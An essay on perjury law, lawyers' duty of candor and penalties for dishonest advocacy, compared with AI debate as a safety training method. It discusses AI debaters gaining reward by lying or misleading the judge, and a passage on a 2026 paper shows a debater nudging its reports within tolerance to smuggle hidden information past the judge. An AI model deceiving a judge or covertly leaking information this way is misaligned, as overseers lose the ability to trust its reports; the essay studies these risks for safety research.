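# Sanctions, Discipline and Reputation as Checks on Advocates' Honesty, and Whether AI Debaters Face Any Equivalent

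## What a lie can cost an advocate, in court and in AI debate

An advocate, such as a lawyer, argues one side of a dispute before a judge, who decides which side wins. Since 2018, researchers have also studied AI debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker AI model picks the winner. In both settings, people hope that a judge who knows less than the advocates can still reach the right answer by hearing them attack each other's case. But an advocate in either setting may win more often by lying.

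A lie can hurt an advocate in two ways. The first is exposure, in which the other side reveals the lie before the judge decides, lowering the liar's chance of winning. The second is a penalty outside the verdict, which does not depend on who wins, such as a fine, a suspended licence, a criminal charge, or the distrust of a judge whom the advocate will meet again. Human lawyers face both. An AI debater plainly faces exposure, but it is much less clear that it faces any penalty outside the verdict.

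### The people in a courtroom

The parties to a case are the people or organisations whose dispute the court has to settle, and each usually has a lawyer to argue for it. Witnesses supply much of the evidence. Either a jury or a judge sitting alone decides what happened. (From here on, "judge" means whoever makes that decision.)

Under the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a fact witness may testify only from personal knowledge of what she saw, heard or did. An expert witness, such as an engineer explaining why a bridge failed, need not have seen the events, but the side that calls the expert must show that the expert's knowledge will probably help the judge and that the opinion rests on enough facts and on reliable methods. Every witness first swears or affirms to tell the truth, in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". Prosecutors cannot charge perjury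 without an oath, as the legal text *§ 18.02 Oath Requirement* notes. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the witness, and may question the witness's credibility as well as the testimony.

Lawyers do not take a witness's oath before they argue, because they are not testifying. Federal judges in the western United States can use the Ninth Circuit's instruction *1.10 What is Not Evidence* to tell jurors that the "lawyers are not witnesses." Jurors who remember the facts differently from a lawyer's closing speech should go by their own memory.

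Courts separate the roles of witness and advocate. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.7. Lawyer as witness*, a lawyer who is likely to be a necessary witness may not, with a few exceptions, also argue the case at trial. A witness speaks from personal knowledge, while an advocate comments on evidence given by others. When one person does both, the judge may not be able to tell whether a statement is proof or an analysis of the proof.

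A lawyer who lies in a closing speech does not commit perjury but does breach the duty of candor. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court. One lie can also have several consequences. *Negotiations Involving Tribunals and Lawyers' Associated Duty of Candor* gives an example in which an insurer's lawyer misleads a magistrate judge, who is trying to settle a case, into believing that the insurer will not pay more than $750,000. The insurer's adjuster then tells the magistrate that, before the conference began, he gave the lawyer authority to pay the full $1 million. The lawyer has broken several conduct rules and lost credibility with that magistrate in this case and later ones.

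### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game with very few rules. Two AI debaters see the same question and state their answers, which may be identical. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever improves one debater's chance of winning reduces the other's by as much.

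Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement raises something the judge had not considered, and the exchange stops when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Training then adjusts the debaters to win more often, usually through self-play, in which one model argues both sides. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

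In AI research, "debate" can also mean that several models discuss a question and settle it by majority vote. Only judge-mediated debate, where the participants argue and somebody else decides, resembles a trial. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes between the two practices.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a recent experiment with AI debate. A Gemini model solves a mathematics problem, and the same model then writes a critique of the solution. A weaker Gemini model, which is not trained, votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward (the number that training pushes a system to increase) is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remainder. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and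 the critic receives 0.25.

The team added penalties to this reward, separate from the verdict, for overlong critiques or rebuttals and for badly formatted output, but none for false statements as such. Kenton and colleagues tried one set of instructions that asked the critic to confirm correct work and another that asked for the strongest evidence against it. Under both, the critic gets the votes that the solver does not, so a critic that honestly agrees with a correct solution can expect almost no reward from a good judge.

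The comparison with court holds only in part. OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), likened debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. But an expert swears an oath and leaves the closing speech to a lawyer, while an AI debater asserts the facts, argues from them and attacks the other side's version in the same few sentences. Courts keep lawyers off the witness stand to avoid confusing testimony with argument, a confusion that is normal in AI debate. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate works only if the material debaters reveal from a source, such as part of a web page or one pixel of an image, cannot itself be a lie. That material serves as evidence, and everything else a debater writes is argument.

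A lawyer argues for the client who hired her, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted AI debaters to choose their own answers so that neither would have to defend a falsehood. In their image experiments, though, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, to see which would win.

### Lies, misleading truths and silence

An advocate can deceive a judge without saying anything false, and the costs differ a good deal with the method.

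A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the judge to believe. It is hard to prove what a human speaker believed, and for an AI debater it is not even clear what would count as believing something. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using questions whose answers they know and treating a debater that argues for a wrong answer as dishonest.

A misleading truth is an accurate statement that leaves a false impression. The classic example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A creditor's lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was in bankruptcy proceedings, whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. Bronston truthfully answered that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months, but he didn't mention that he had also had a personal account in Switzerland for years. The Court overturned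 his perjury conviction because the statute covers only statements that the witness does not believe, and Bronston believed what he had said. In the Court's view, the lawyer should have asked another question.

That remedy suits witnesses, who speak when questioned. In a footnote, the Court noted that the law is stricter with people accused of fraud when they mislead by selecting true statements, partly because they choose and arrange what they say. An AI debater writing its own turns looks more like a fraud defendant than like Bronston, because it chooses the facts, the order and the emphasis. Unless the rules of the debate include cross-examination, nobody can make it answer a particular question.

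Even cross-examination leaves room for small inaccuracies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater reports, at each step of a long computation, how likely the next bit is to be a 1. The opponent may challenge any report. The judge then checks that single report by sampling, and rules against the first debater only if the error reaches a small tolerance. Within that tolerance, the debater can nudge its reports up or down at almost no risk. The paper shows that the pattern of nudges can carry information about something the judge never asked about, even when the verdict is correct. The total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each nudge is tiny. This is a mathematical result about an idealised game in which the debater already has a second goal besides winning, so it doesn't show how often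 trained models would do this.

Silence means leaving out something that would hurt one's own side. Courts mostly permit it, since each lawyer presents one side and expects the opponent to present the other. But a lawyer must point out a directly adverse legal authority that the other side has missed, and in some circumstances a failure to disclose amounts to a false statement. AI debate has no general duty of this kind, and its length limits make many omissions unavoidable. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to a maximum of 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment. A critic with 50 words has to drop most of what it could have said, and the judge cannot easily tell whether it left out a point because the point was damaging or because there was no room.

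A debater's silence can help the judge when replying would be easy. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one genuine pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can take that as an admission that Alice told the truth.

### When a lie pays

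Whether a lie pays depends on a handful of quantities. Let *g* be the rise in the chance of winning if the judge believes the lie, *c* the fall if the other side exposes it, and *q* the probability of exposure. Let *V* be what winning is worth, *F* the size of a penalty outside the verdict and *p* the probability that it follows. Then, on average, the lie pays when

*V* × [(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *c*] > *p* × *F*

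The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A case is worth 100,000. A lie adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning if the judge believes it and takes off 30 if it is exposed, which happens 20% of the time. On average, the lie adds 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points, worth 2,000. An outside penalty of 50,000 would deter the lie only if the chance of incurring it exceeded 4%, because 4% of 50,000 is 2,000.

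If exposure rises to 25%, the gain is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, and no outside penalty is needed. In general the break-even rate of exposure is *g* / (*g* + *c*), here 10 / 40. The same invented case at other rates looks like this:

| Chance of exposure | Average gain in chance of winning | Worth | Chance of a 50,000 penalty that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | 6,000 | 12% |
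| 15% | 4 points | 4,000 | 8% |
| 20% | 2 points | 2,000 | 4% |
| 25% | 0 points | 0 | none needed |

Penalties usually depend on somebody finding the lie. Suppose that courts can punish only the lies that opponents expose during the case. At 20% exposure, the required 4% chance of punishment means punishing one exposed lie in five. At 10% exposure, the required chance is 12%, so a penalty of 50,000 cannot deter the lie even if courts punish every exposed lie. The penalty would have to exceed 60,000, or some lies would have to be discovered after the verdict. Outside penalties can therefore make up for weak rebuttal, but they are less effective where rebuttal is weak.

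The example also gives the advocate the whole value of the case. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings would gain only about 667 from the lie, and a 1.3% chance of the same penalty would cancel that gain. The client keeps most of the benefit, while the lawyer risks the licence. An AI debater has no client to share the reward with. If winning earns a reward of 1 and losing earns 0, the same lie raises its average reward by 0.02, and training tends to strengthen whatever raises the average.

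A misleading but true statement can benefit an advocate as much as a lie, even if it sways the judge less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it gains only 5 points when it works but loses only 10 when the opponent exposes it, since the advocate can still point out that nothing they said was false. At 20% exposure, the expected gain is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, the same as for the outright lie, and the outside penalty is less likely to apply.

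This calculation leaves out conscience, and plenty of lawyers and witnesses would not lie whatever the result. People disagree about what keeps the others honest. One view is that legal penalties do, because prosecution, court sanctions and professional discipline make *p* × *F* larger than the gain. Another is that reputation does, because an advocate whom a judge has caught lying is at a disadvantage in every later case before that judge. A third is that rebuttal is enough, because a competent opponent exposes lies often enough, and with enough damage to the liar's present case, that lying stops being worthwhile. An AI debater rewarded only by the verdict has *g*, *c* and *q* but no *F* unless its designers add one. Does it face anything comparable to what human advocates face outside the verdict, and if not, can designers add such penalties to its training?

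## Perjury law and the penalties for false testimony

The case for legal penalties starts with witnesses, because lawyers build their arguments from testimony. A lawyer who wants to tell a jury that the defendant was in another city on the night of the robbery needs somebody to swear to it. If the threat of prison keeps that person honest, the lawyer has to argue from honest testimony. Prosecutors can also charge a witness with perjury after the verdict, even if the lie fooled everyone in the courtroom.

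### What prosecutors have to prove

United States federal law has two main perjury offences, both in the United States Code's *Perjury* (2024) chapter. Section 1621 covers sworn statements in any federal matter where the law authorises an oath. Congress added section 1623 in 1970 to make it easier to prosecute lies told to courts and to grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring serious criminal charges. Under either section, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly made a false and material statement under oath.

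Since 1976, a person who signs a written declaration "under penalty of perjury" has faced the same liability as a sworn witness, even without a spoken oath.

Perjury requires a false statement, so a misleading but true answer like Samuel Bronston's does not count. Prosecutors also cannot rely on an answer to a question too vague to understand. But the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* explains that a witness who understood the question and lied cannot use an ambiguity found later as a defense.

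A statement is material if it could influence the decision, even if it doesn't. A witness who lies is therefore just as guilty if the judge doesn't believe the lie.

Knowledge means the witness did not believe what she was saying. Confusion, mistake and bad memory are defences, but under section 1623 a witness who deliberately avoided learning the truth can count as knowing it.

Both offences carry up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. In April 2024 Congress raised the maximum prison term under section 1623 to ten years for lies told to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. That court usually hears only from the government, so the penalty matters more because no opponent is there to expose a lie.

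### The two-witness rule and recantation

The two sections differ most in how prosecutors prove the lie and in whether the witness can take it back.

| | Section 1621 | Section 1623 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the statement was false | Two witnesses, or one witness and independent supporting evidence | Any evidence that convinces a jury beyond reasonable doubt |
| Two sworn statements that cannot both be true | Prosecutors must prove which one was false | The contradiction is enough, unless the witness believed each statement when making it |
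| Taking back the lie | No defence | A defence in limited circumstances |

The two-witness rule comes from the common law. The evidence supporting a single witness can be modest. *Nothing but the Truth* (Aycock, 1993) recounts a case in which the court accepted a police officer's testimony backed by a traffic ticket. The Supreme Court defended the rule in 1945, reasoning that "equally honest witnesses may well have different recollections of the same event". Without the rule, a losing party could accuse every hostile witness of perjury, and a conviction would need only one person's word against another's. But the rule also makes a witness who lies about a private conversation fairly safe, because usually only one other person heard it. Congress dropped the rule from section 1623, so a single convincing witness can now be enough when the lie was told in court.

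Recantation is a harder question, because a penalty that deters lying can also deter witnesses from admitting they lied. The leading case under the older offence is *United States v. Norris* (1937). George Norris told a committee investigating campaign spending that he had received no money for his campaign. The next day, after another witness had contradicted him, he admitted receiving $500 and $50. The Supreme Court held that the crime was complete as soon as he made the false statement. It reasoned that witnesses would have less incentive to tell the truth the first time if they could escape liability by withdrawing a lie.

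Under section 1623, a witness can bar prosecution by admitting the lie in the same proceeding. Most courts allow this only if the lie has not yet substantially affected the proceeding and it is not yet obvious that somebody will expose it, but one federal appeals court has held that either condition is enough.

Aycock objected that prosecutors can avoid this defence by charging the same lie under section 1621. He imagined a grand jury witness who denies knowing a suspect, then remembers him from elementary school and corrects herself before the next question. She could still face prosecution, so a frightened witness might do better to stick to the lie. The example is somewhat stronger than the cases he drew on. In *Norris*, and in a 1973 case in which a federal appeals court worried about this tactic, the witnesses admitted the truth only when exposure was already obvious, so the newer defence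 would have failed too. An immediate correction may also help show that the witness never meant to deceive. Still, the prosecutor chooses the charge, and a witness deciding whether to correct a lie cannot know which charge to expect.

### How a lawyer can be guilty

A lawyer who persuades a witness to lie under oath commits subornation of perjury, which also carries up to five years in prison. The witness must actually commit perjury, and the lawyer must know that the testimony is false. The Congressional Research Service cites the case of Daum, a criminal defence lawyer whom a court found to have told a witness to swear falsely to having taken certain photographs. Daum argued on appeal that the trial court had not found that he acted willfully. The appeals court replied that, given his experience of criminal defence, the instruction itself was enough to support the conclusion that he had.

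Prosecutors seldom charge subornation of perjury, perhaps because they can charge obstruction of justice instead, which doesn't require the witness to go through with the lie. A lawyer who merely learns that a client plans to lie is governed mainly by the duty of candor.

English law has similar offences. Under the Perjury Act 1911, a sworn witness who wilfully makes a material statement that he knows to be false, or does not believe to be true, can go to prison for up to seven years. A court cannot convict solely on one witness's evidence that the statement was false, which is a version of the two-witness rule. But much written evidence in English civil cases carries a signed "statement of truth" instead of an oath. Someone who signs one without honestly believing the contents risks up to two years in prison for contempt of court. The opposing party can bring the contempt proceedings with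 a judge's permission, so punishment does not depend on a public prosecutor.

### Bronston's answer

In *Bronston*, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far perjury law applies to a witness who deceives with true statements. A creditor's lawyer asked Bronston, a film producer, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. Asked whether he had ever had any, he answered only that his company had once had one. The lawyer then asked whether anyone else held Swiss accounts on Bronston's behalf, and never returned to the question Bronston had avoided. Bronston had previously had a personal account in Geneva, with deposits and cheques of more than $180,000.

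The trial judge told the jury that it could convict on an answer that was not literally false if, in context, it amounted to a false statement. The jury convicted, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Court relied on the wording of the statute and the lawyer's failure to ask a follow-up question, but it was also concerned about honest witnesses. Under pressure, they often give answers that miss the question, and they too could be convicted if juries were allowed to guess at an intention to mislead.

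The protection may not cover a witness who knowingly understates a number. The trial judge gave the example of a witness who is asked how many times he entered a shop that day and says five when he knows it was fifty. The Supreme Court doubted that such an answer is even technically true, because whether an answer is true depends on the question. The answer also gives the questioner no hint that anything is missing.

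In 2025 the justices returned to the line between false and misleading statements, in a case about a different statute, which prohibits false statements made to influence a federal bank regulator. As The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) recounts, Patrick Thompson had taken three loans totalling $219,000 and told the regulator's representatives that he had borrowed $110,000. The Court held unanimously that the statute does not cover statements that are misleading but true. It left the lower courts to decide whether Thompson's statement was false, according to the ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren't illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*.

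In *Bronston*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a perjury prosecution is "not the sole, or even the primary, safeguard against errant testimony." It borrowed an explanation from Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French political writer, of why France executed perjurers when England only put them in the pillory. He argued that an accused person in England could call witnesses to contradict the false ones, while in France he could not, so France used the severe penalty as a substitute for rebuttal.

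But the follow-up question works as well as it does because lying in response is a crime. Suppose the lawyer had asked, "Did you personally ever have an account in Switzerland?" Bronston could not have evaded this with a true but misleading answer. He would have had to admit it, refuse to answer in front of his creditors, or commit a felony by lying. If lying carried no penalty, he could simply have said no, and the lawyer would have needed independent evidence of the Geneva account to get any further.

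### Longer sentences, but no damages

A separate perjury trial is slow and expensive, and prosecutors may see little point in one after a defendant has gone to prison. Federal sentencing rules offer a cheaper route by letting the judge raise a defendant's offence level for lying at trial. In *United States v. Dunnigan* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1993), Sharon Dunnigan denied any part in a cocaine conspiracy after five prosecution witnesses had described her role. The prosecution then called a man who said he had bought crack cocaine from her in a sale that police monitored. After the jury convicted her, the trial judge found that she had lied, raised her offence level from 22 to 24, and sentenced her to 51 months.

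Dunnigan argued that the sentence increase would punish defendants for testifying. The Court answered that the right to testify does not include a right to commit perjury. A conviction alone does not justify the increase, because a jury can reject testimony that was honest but mistaken. If the defendant objects, the judge must make findings that cover every element of perjury. The judge only needs to find that perjury was more likely than not, a much lower standard than a criminal trial requires. The judge who heard the lie imposes the penalty at the sentencing hearing, which would take place anyway.

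According to the Congressional Research Service, a rise from level 15 to level 17 moves a first offender's recommended sentence from 18 to 24 months up to 24 to 30 months. Suppose that judges always impose this increase for false testimony and always sentence at the bottom of the range. A defendant who has an 80% chance of conviction if he tells the truth then has an expected sentence of 14.4 months (80% of 18). If he lies and cuts the chance of conviction to 70%, his expected sentence rises to 16.8 months (70% of 24). Lying shortens his expected sentence only if it lowers the chance of conviction by more than 20 percentage points.

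Real defendants may weigh the decision to lie differently, since a conviction harms them beyond the months in prison and a judge may not find perjury. The penalty also applies only to defendants who are convicted. Someone who lies well enough to be acquitted has no sentence to lengthen, so the rule is weakest against the most effective lies.

People harmed by false testimony usually cannot sue the witness. In *Briscoe v. La Hue* (1983), a man convicted of burgling a house trailer sued a police officer for $100,000. The officer had testified that a partial thumbprint from the scene could have come from no more than 50 to 100 people in Bloomington, Indiana. Briscoe said this was perjury, because the FBI and the state police considered the print too incomplete to be of any value. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that he was right and still ruled against him. It held that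 witnesses, including police officers, have absolute immunity from damages for their trial testimony, even if they knowingly lie.

The justices worried that some honest witnesses might refuse to come forward if the losing side could sue them afterwards, and that others might shade their accounts in favour of whoever seemed most likely to sue, perhaps by exaggerating their doubts. An honest witness might also struggle to prove, years later, that her testimony was true. So letting injured parties sue witnesses could make testimony less accurate overall, even though it would punish some liars. Criminal prosecution carries less of this risk because a public official decides whether to bring the charge and has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, but these limits also leave many lies unpunished.

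### Why a rare penalty might be enough

Defenders of perjury law can argue that it deters lying even though prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *False declarations before grand jury or court*, a page of federal enforcement data, listed only two prosecutions under section 1623 for the fiscal year up to March 2026. But the deterrent is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, and prison is a very large penalty. In the invented case from the opening section, the lie was worth 2,000 on average. If a perjury conviction would cost the witness the equivalent of 1,000,000 in lost freedom and earnings, a one in 500 chance of conviction cancels the gain. An even smaller deterrent would be enough for a witness with no stake in the case who would be lying as a small favour to a friend.

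The U.S. Supreme Court also argued in *Dunnigan* that all testimony "has greater value" because of the oath and the penalties behind it. Without a penalty, a defendant would risk nothing by lying, so guilty and innocent defendants alike would deny everything, and the judge would learn very little from a denial. The threat of punishment makes testifying under oath riskier for liars than for honest people.

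Suppose that 100 people could offer a judge an alibi, and half of the alibis are false. If the threat of prison keeps 40 of the 50 liars from testifying, 50 of the 60 remaining witnesses are honest. The judge can then be about 83% confident in a sworn alibi, up from 50%. The threat makes honest witnesses more believable, even though some liars still testify. This is why the justices could call sworn testimony "as much a protection for the accused as it is a threat."

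Both arguments are plausible, but the Court offered no measurements for either. The first gets weaker as the stakes rise. If the case in the earlier example were worth 10,000,000, the same two-point gain would be worth 200,000, and the chance of conviction would have to reach 20%. Lawmakers cannot keep increasing the punishment to make up for this. Aycock notes that the historical penalties for perjury ran from cutting out the tongue to death, but the English common law came to treat excessive severity as a danger because it could frighten honest witnesses away. The first argument also assumes that witnesses have some idea of the odds. A five-year maximum will not deter a witness who believes that nobody faces charges. The second argument depends on the first, because a judge cannot use a threat that liars ignore to tell who is honest.

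### What perjury law leaves out

Perjury law works best on plain statements of fact, such as whether a witness signed a document. An expert who swears to an opinion she does not hold can in principle commit perjury, and the legal definition that Aycock quotes covers opinion and belief as well as fact. In practice, such cases are harder because prosecutors would have to prove what she privately thought, and another expert's disagreement would not prove that.

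In *Briscoe*, the justices observed that even a witness testifying to facts can keep the oath and still choose how much detail to give, what to emphasise and how certain to sound. *Bronston* allows a witness to mislead by selecting true facts if the questioner doesn't notice. Lawyers also do much of the selecting, because they decide which witnesses to call and what to ask.

Perjury law's largest omission is lawyers' own argument, which is unsworn. Section 1001, a broad federal law, makes it a crime to lie to the government even when not under oath, and a false statement to a federal investigator can bring five years in prison. But it exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to the judge in a court case. A lawyer can therefore commit a felony by lying to an investigator about a client's bank account, while the same lie told to the judge during argument is neither perjury nor an offence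 under section 1001.

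## What lawyers must tell the court, and what they may leave out

Perjury law does not cover lawyers' arguments, so courts rely on rules of professional conduct. Most American states base their rules on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, first adopted in 1983. The Model Rules have no force until a state adopts them, and states often change the wording. A lawyer who breaks a state's version risks discipline, which can include disbarment.

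### The duty of candor

Model Rule 3.3 covers what lawyers owe the court. Nebraska's version, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes with official comments, follows it closely.

The rule bans knowingly false statements to the court. In 2002 the ABA dropped the requirement that they be material, so a lawyer can break the rule with a lie that could not have affected the decision. A witness who told the same lie under oath would not commit perjury. A lawyer who later learns that she made a false statement to the court has to correct it only if it was material.

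Court documents usually set out the client's version of events, and a lawyer can file them without knowing personally whether that version is true. But when she tells the judge something from her own knowledge, such as that she posted a letter on Tuesday, she must know it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. *Candor in Context*, a chapter on lawyers' honesty, describes the usual view that lawyers who represent themselves owe the court the same candor.

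The duty to point out adverse law covers only rulings that control the case. Suppose a tenant's lawyer in Omaha argues that a landlord must give 30 days' notice, knowing that Nebraska's highest court rejected this argument two years ago. If the landlord's lawyer overlooks the ruling, the tenant's lawyer must tell the judge about it. She may then argue that the ruling was wrong or that her client's case is different. She does not have to mention a similar ruling from Iowa, because Iowa rulings do not bind Nebraska courts. The comments justify this duty by describing legal argument as a discussion meant to find the law that applies.

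A lawyer may not offer evidence that she knows is false, whatever the client wants. *Lawyers' Duty of Candor and the Problem of False Testimony* points out that offering it breaks the rule even if she had no part in making it up. If only part of a witness's testimony would be false, the lawyer may still call the witness but must keep the false part out.

Sometimes she learns the truth only after the judge has heard the evidence. The Nebraska comments describe what she should do next:

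1. She talks to the client in private, explains her duty to the court and asks for help in withdrawing or correcting the evidence.
2. If the client refuses, she considers asking the judge for permission to leave the case.
3. If she cannot leave, or if leaving would not undo the damage, she tells the judge whatever is necessary to put things right, even if the client told it to her in confidence.

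The judge may then tell the jury, order a new trial or do nothing. The lawyer's duty ends when the last appeal is over or the time for appealing has passed. If she learns a week later that her client won with false testimony, this rule does not require her to reveal it.

Lawyers must disclose the most when the other side is absent. A lawyer seeking an emergency order, such as a temporary restraining order, may go to a judge before the opponent can respond. She must then disclose every material fact she knows that would help the judge make an informed decision, including facts that hurt her client. So the rule's drafters relied on rebuttal to fill in what lawyers leave out at an ordinary trial, and required lawyers to volunteer facts when there would be no rebuttal.

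### Other rules about honesty

Four other parts of the Model Rules limit what lawyers can say and do in a dispute. Under Rule 3.1, a lawyer may not bring or defend a claim without a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. A good-faith argument for changing the law is enough, and a criminal defence lawyer may always make the prosecution prove every part of its case.

Rule 3.4 bans falsifying evidence and helping a witness to testify falsely. It also stops lawyers at trial from claiming personal knowledge of disputed facts, unless they are testifying, and from giving their opinion on who is telling the truth. This makes it easier for a lawyer to argue honestly for a position she doesn't believe. For example, she can say "the evidence does not show that my client was there" without saying what she believes.

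Lawyers have more freedom with people outside the court. Rule 4.1 bans knowingly false statements to them only when the fact or law is material, and the ABA's comments say that a party's intentions about settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts. A lawyer can therefore usually tell an opponent that her client won't pay more than $750,000 even if the client would. The insurer's lawyer in the opening section broke the rules by giving a magistrate judge the same impression.

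Rule 8.4(c), the broadest, makes any "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation" professional misconduct. Courts have disciplined lawyers under it for lies unrelated to legal work.

Under Rule 8.3, a lawyer who knows that another lawyer has broken the rules in a way that raises a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty must also inform the professional authorities. Opposing lawyers are well placed to notice dishonesty because they know the case and check each other's claims. But the duty does not cover confidential information. A lawyer who learns from a client that the client's previous lawyer forged a document would normally need the client's consent to report it.

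### What an honest lawyer may still do

A lawyer who obeys all these rules can still leave a judge with a false picture. She may argue for a client she believes is in the wrong, as long as the argument has some basis. She may also discredit a witness who is telling the truth.

A lawyer whose client has admitted a robbery to him may still question a passer-by who correctly identifies the client. If she saw the robber at night, from across the street and without her glasses, the lawyer may ask about all three and then argue that the jury cannot be sure. Even if she answers every question truthfully, the jury may wrongly decide that she was mistaken.

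The Bar Standards Board regulates barristers (specialist courtroom lawyers) in England and Wales. Under its guidance, a barrister whose client has confessed may still test the prosecution's witnesses and argue that the prosecution has not proved its case. She may not suggest that somebody else committed the crime or call witnesses to support a false alibi. Either approach could lead to an acquittal, but the first does not involve putting forward a story she knows is untrue.

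Lawyers are usually free to stay silent about facts that hurt their side. Marvin Frankel, then a federal trial judge in New York, complained in a lecture that courts wait passively for whatever the parties choose to present and almost never know what they held back. In *The Search for Truth*, Frankel (1975) wrote that the ethical standards created "no positive obligation at all to the truth." But in civil cases each side can demand documents from the other before trial, and under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused. Even so, a civil defendant's lawyer who finds a witness who would help the plaintiff generally has no duty to mention that person unless the opponent asks or a procedural rule requires it.

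### Not asking

Most of the duty of candor depends on what the lawyer actually knows. Under the Nebraska comments, a lawyer may offer evidence that she reasonably believes, but does not know, is false. She may also refuse to offer it, unless it is a criminal defendant's testimony. If the defendant insists on testifying and she only suspects he will lie, she must let him. But a regulator can infer knowledge from the circumstances, and under the comments a lawyer should not ignore an obvious falsehood.

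This standard protects clients from lawyers who are too quick to disbelieve them. It also rewards lawyers for not finding out whether a client is telling the truth. If a client has not said whether he was at the scene, his lawyer can more easily call a friend to testify that the client was somewhere else. Frankel thought lawyers often knew their client's position was false, and in many more cases avoided learning too much. He gave the example of a lawyer who finds it convenient not to listen to a client's tape recordings. He admitted that such claims rested on his own experience and on conversations with other judges, so they don't show how common the practice was.

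Frankel returned to the subject in 1999 in *Some Comments on Our Constitutionalized Adversary System by Monroe H. Freedman*, after a well-known law professor said that he never asked criminal defendants whether they had done it. Frankel compared this to a doctor who avoids asking where it hurts. He argued that any lawyer with an innocent client would find out everything the client knew, to prevent a wrongful conviction, so lawyers who don't ask must already think the client is guilty and want to be able to deny knowing it. That goes a little too far, because a lawyer often can't tell which clients are innocent until she has asked. She can also learn a lot by asking what the police are likely to say. But Frankel was right that refusing to ask would be a strange way to defend someone the lawyer believed was innocent.

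English barristers face a stricter test in one respect. They must not knowingly or *recklessly* mislead the court, and the Bar Standards Board defines recklessness as being indifferent to whether something is true. A barrister who tells a judge that a company has no other assets, without caring whether this is true, breaks the rule even if she doesn't know that it is false. The American rules narrow this difference by also expecting lawyers to inquire diligently before making factual claims of their own. English barristers don't have to investigate their clients' stories, and they may present a client's account even if they don't believe it.

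### The client who plans to lie

The rules are hardest to apply when a criminal defendant tells his lawyer the truth and then says he will testify falsely. The law professor Monroe Freedman argued in a 1966 lecture that defence lawyers had three duties they could not always fulfil together. They had to learn everything relevant the client knew, keep it secret, and be candid with the court.

A lawyer can satisfy any two of these duties by giving up the third. She can avoid questioning her client, but then she goes into court badly prepared. She can question him and then reveal his lie, but that betrays a client who trusted her to keep his secrets. Or she can question him and keep quiet, which lets the court hear testimony she knows is false.

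Freedman chose to give up candor. According to Canadian Lawyer (2015), he held that the lawyer should make every effort to talk the client out of lying, but say nothing if the client lies anyway. He worried that clients would stop confiding in lawyers who might expose them, and that lawyers would then have no chance to dissuade them. Freedman (2008) recounts in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* that the lecture led to disbarment proceedings against him, which were dismissed after four months.

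The U.S. Supreme Court addressed part of the problem in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986). Emanuel Whiteside had stabbed a man in Iowa and claimed self-defence. He first told his lawyer that he had not seen a gun in the man's hand, though he believed there was one. Shortly before trial he said he had seen something metallic, explaining that he would lose if he didn't say so. The lawyer told him that self-defence did not require the man to have had a gun, and that he would inform the judge if Whiteside testified falsely. Whiteside testified that he believed the man was reaching for a gun, admitted that he had not seen one, and was convicted of murder.

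A federal appeals court ruled that the lawyer's threat had denied Whiteside effective legal help. All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed, since a defendant has no right to a lawyer's help in committing perjury. But their ruling settled only the constitutional question. Justice Brennan pointed out in a separate opinion that the Court had no authority to write ethics rules for lawyers in state courts, so states could still choose their own.

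Most of the disagreement is about disclosure. In 1987 the ABA's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer who knows a client has committed perjury must tell the court if she cannot persuade the client to correct it. The committee called this "a major policy change" in a passage that UMKC School of Law reproduces. New York's current rule also includes disclosure among the steps a lawyer may have to take. *Simon on New Rules* notes that the state's old code treated past and future perjury very differently.

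For more than twenty years, until 2006, North Dakota Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1984) required lawyers to reveal false evidence that they had offered, unless it came from the client's own testimony.

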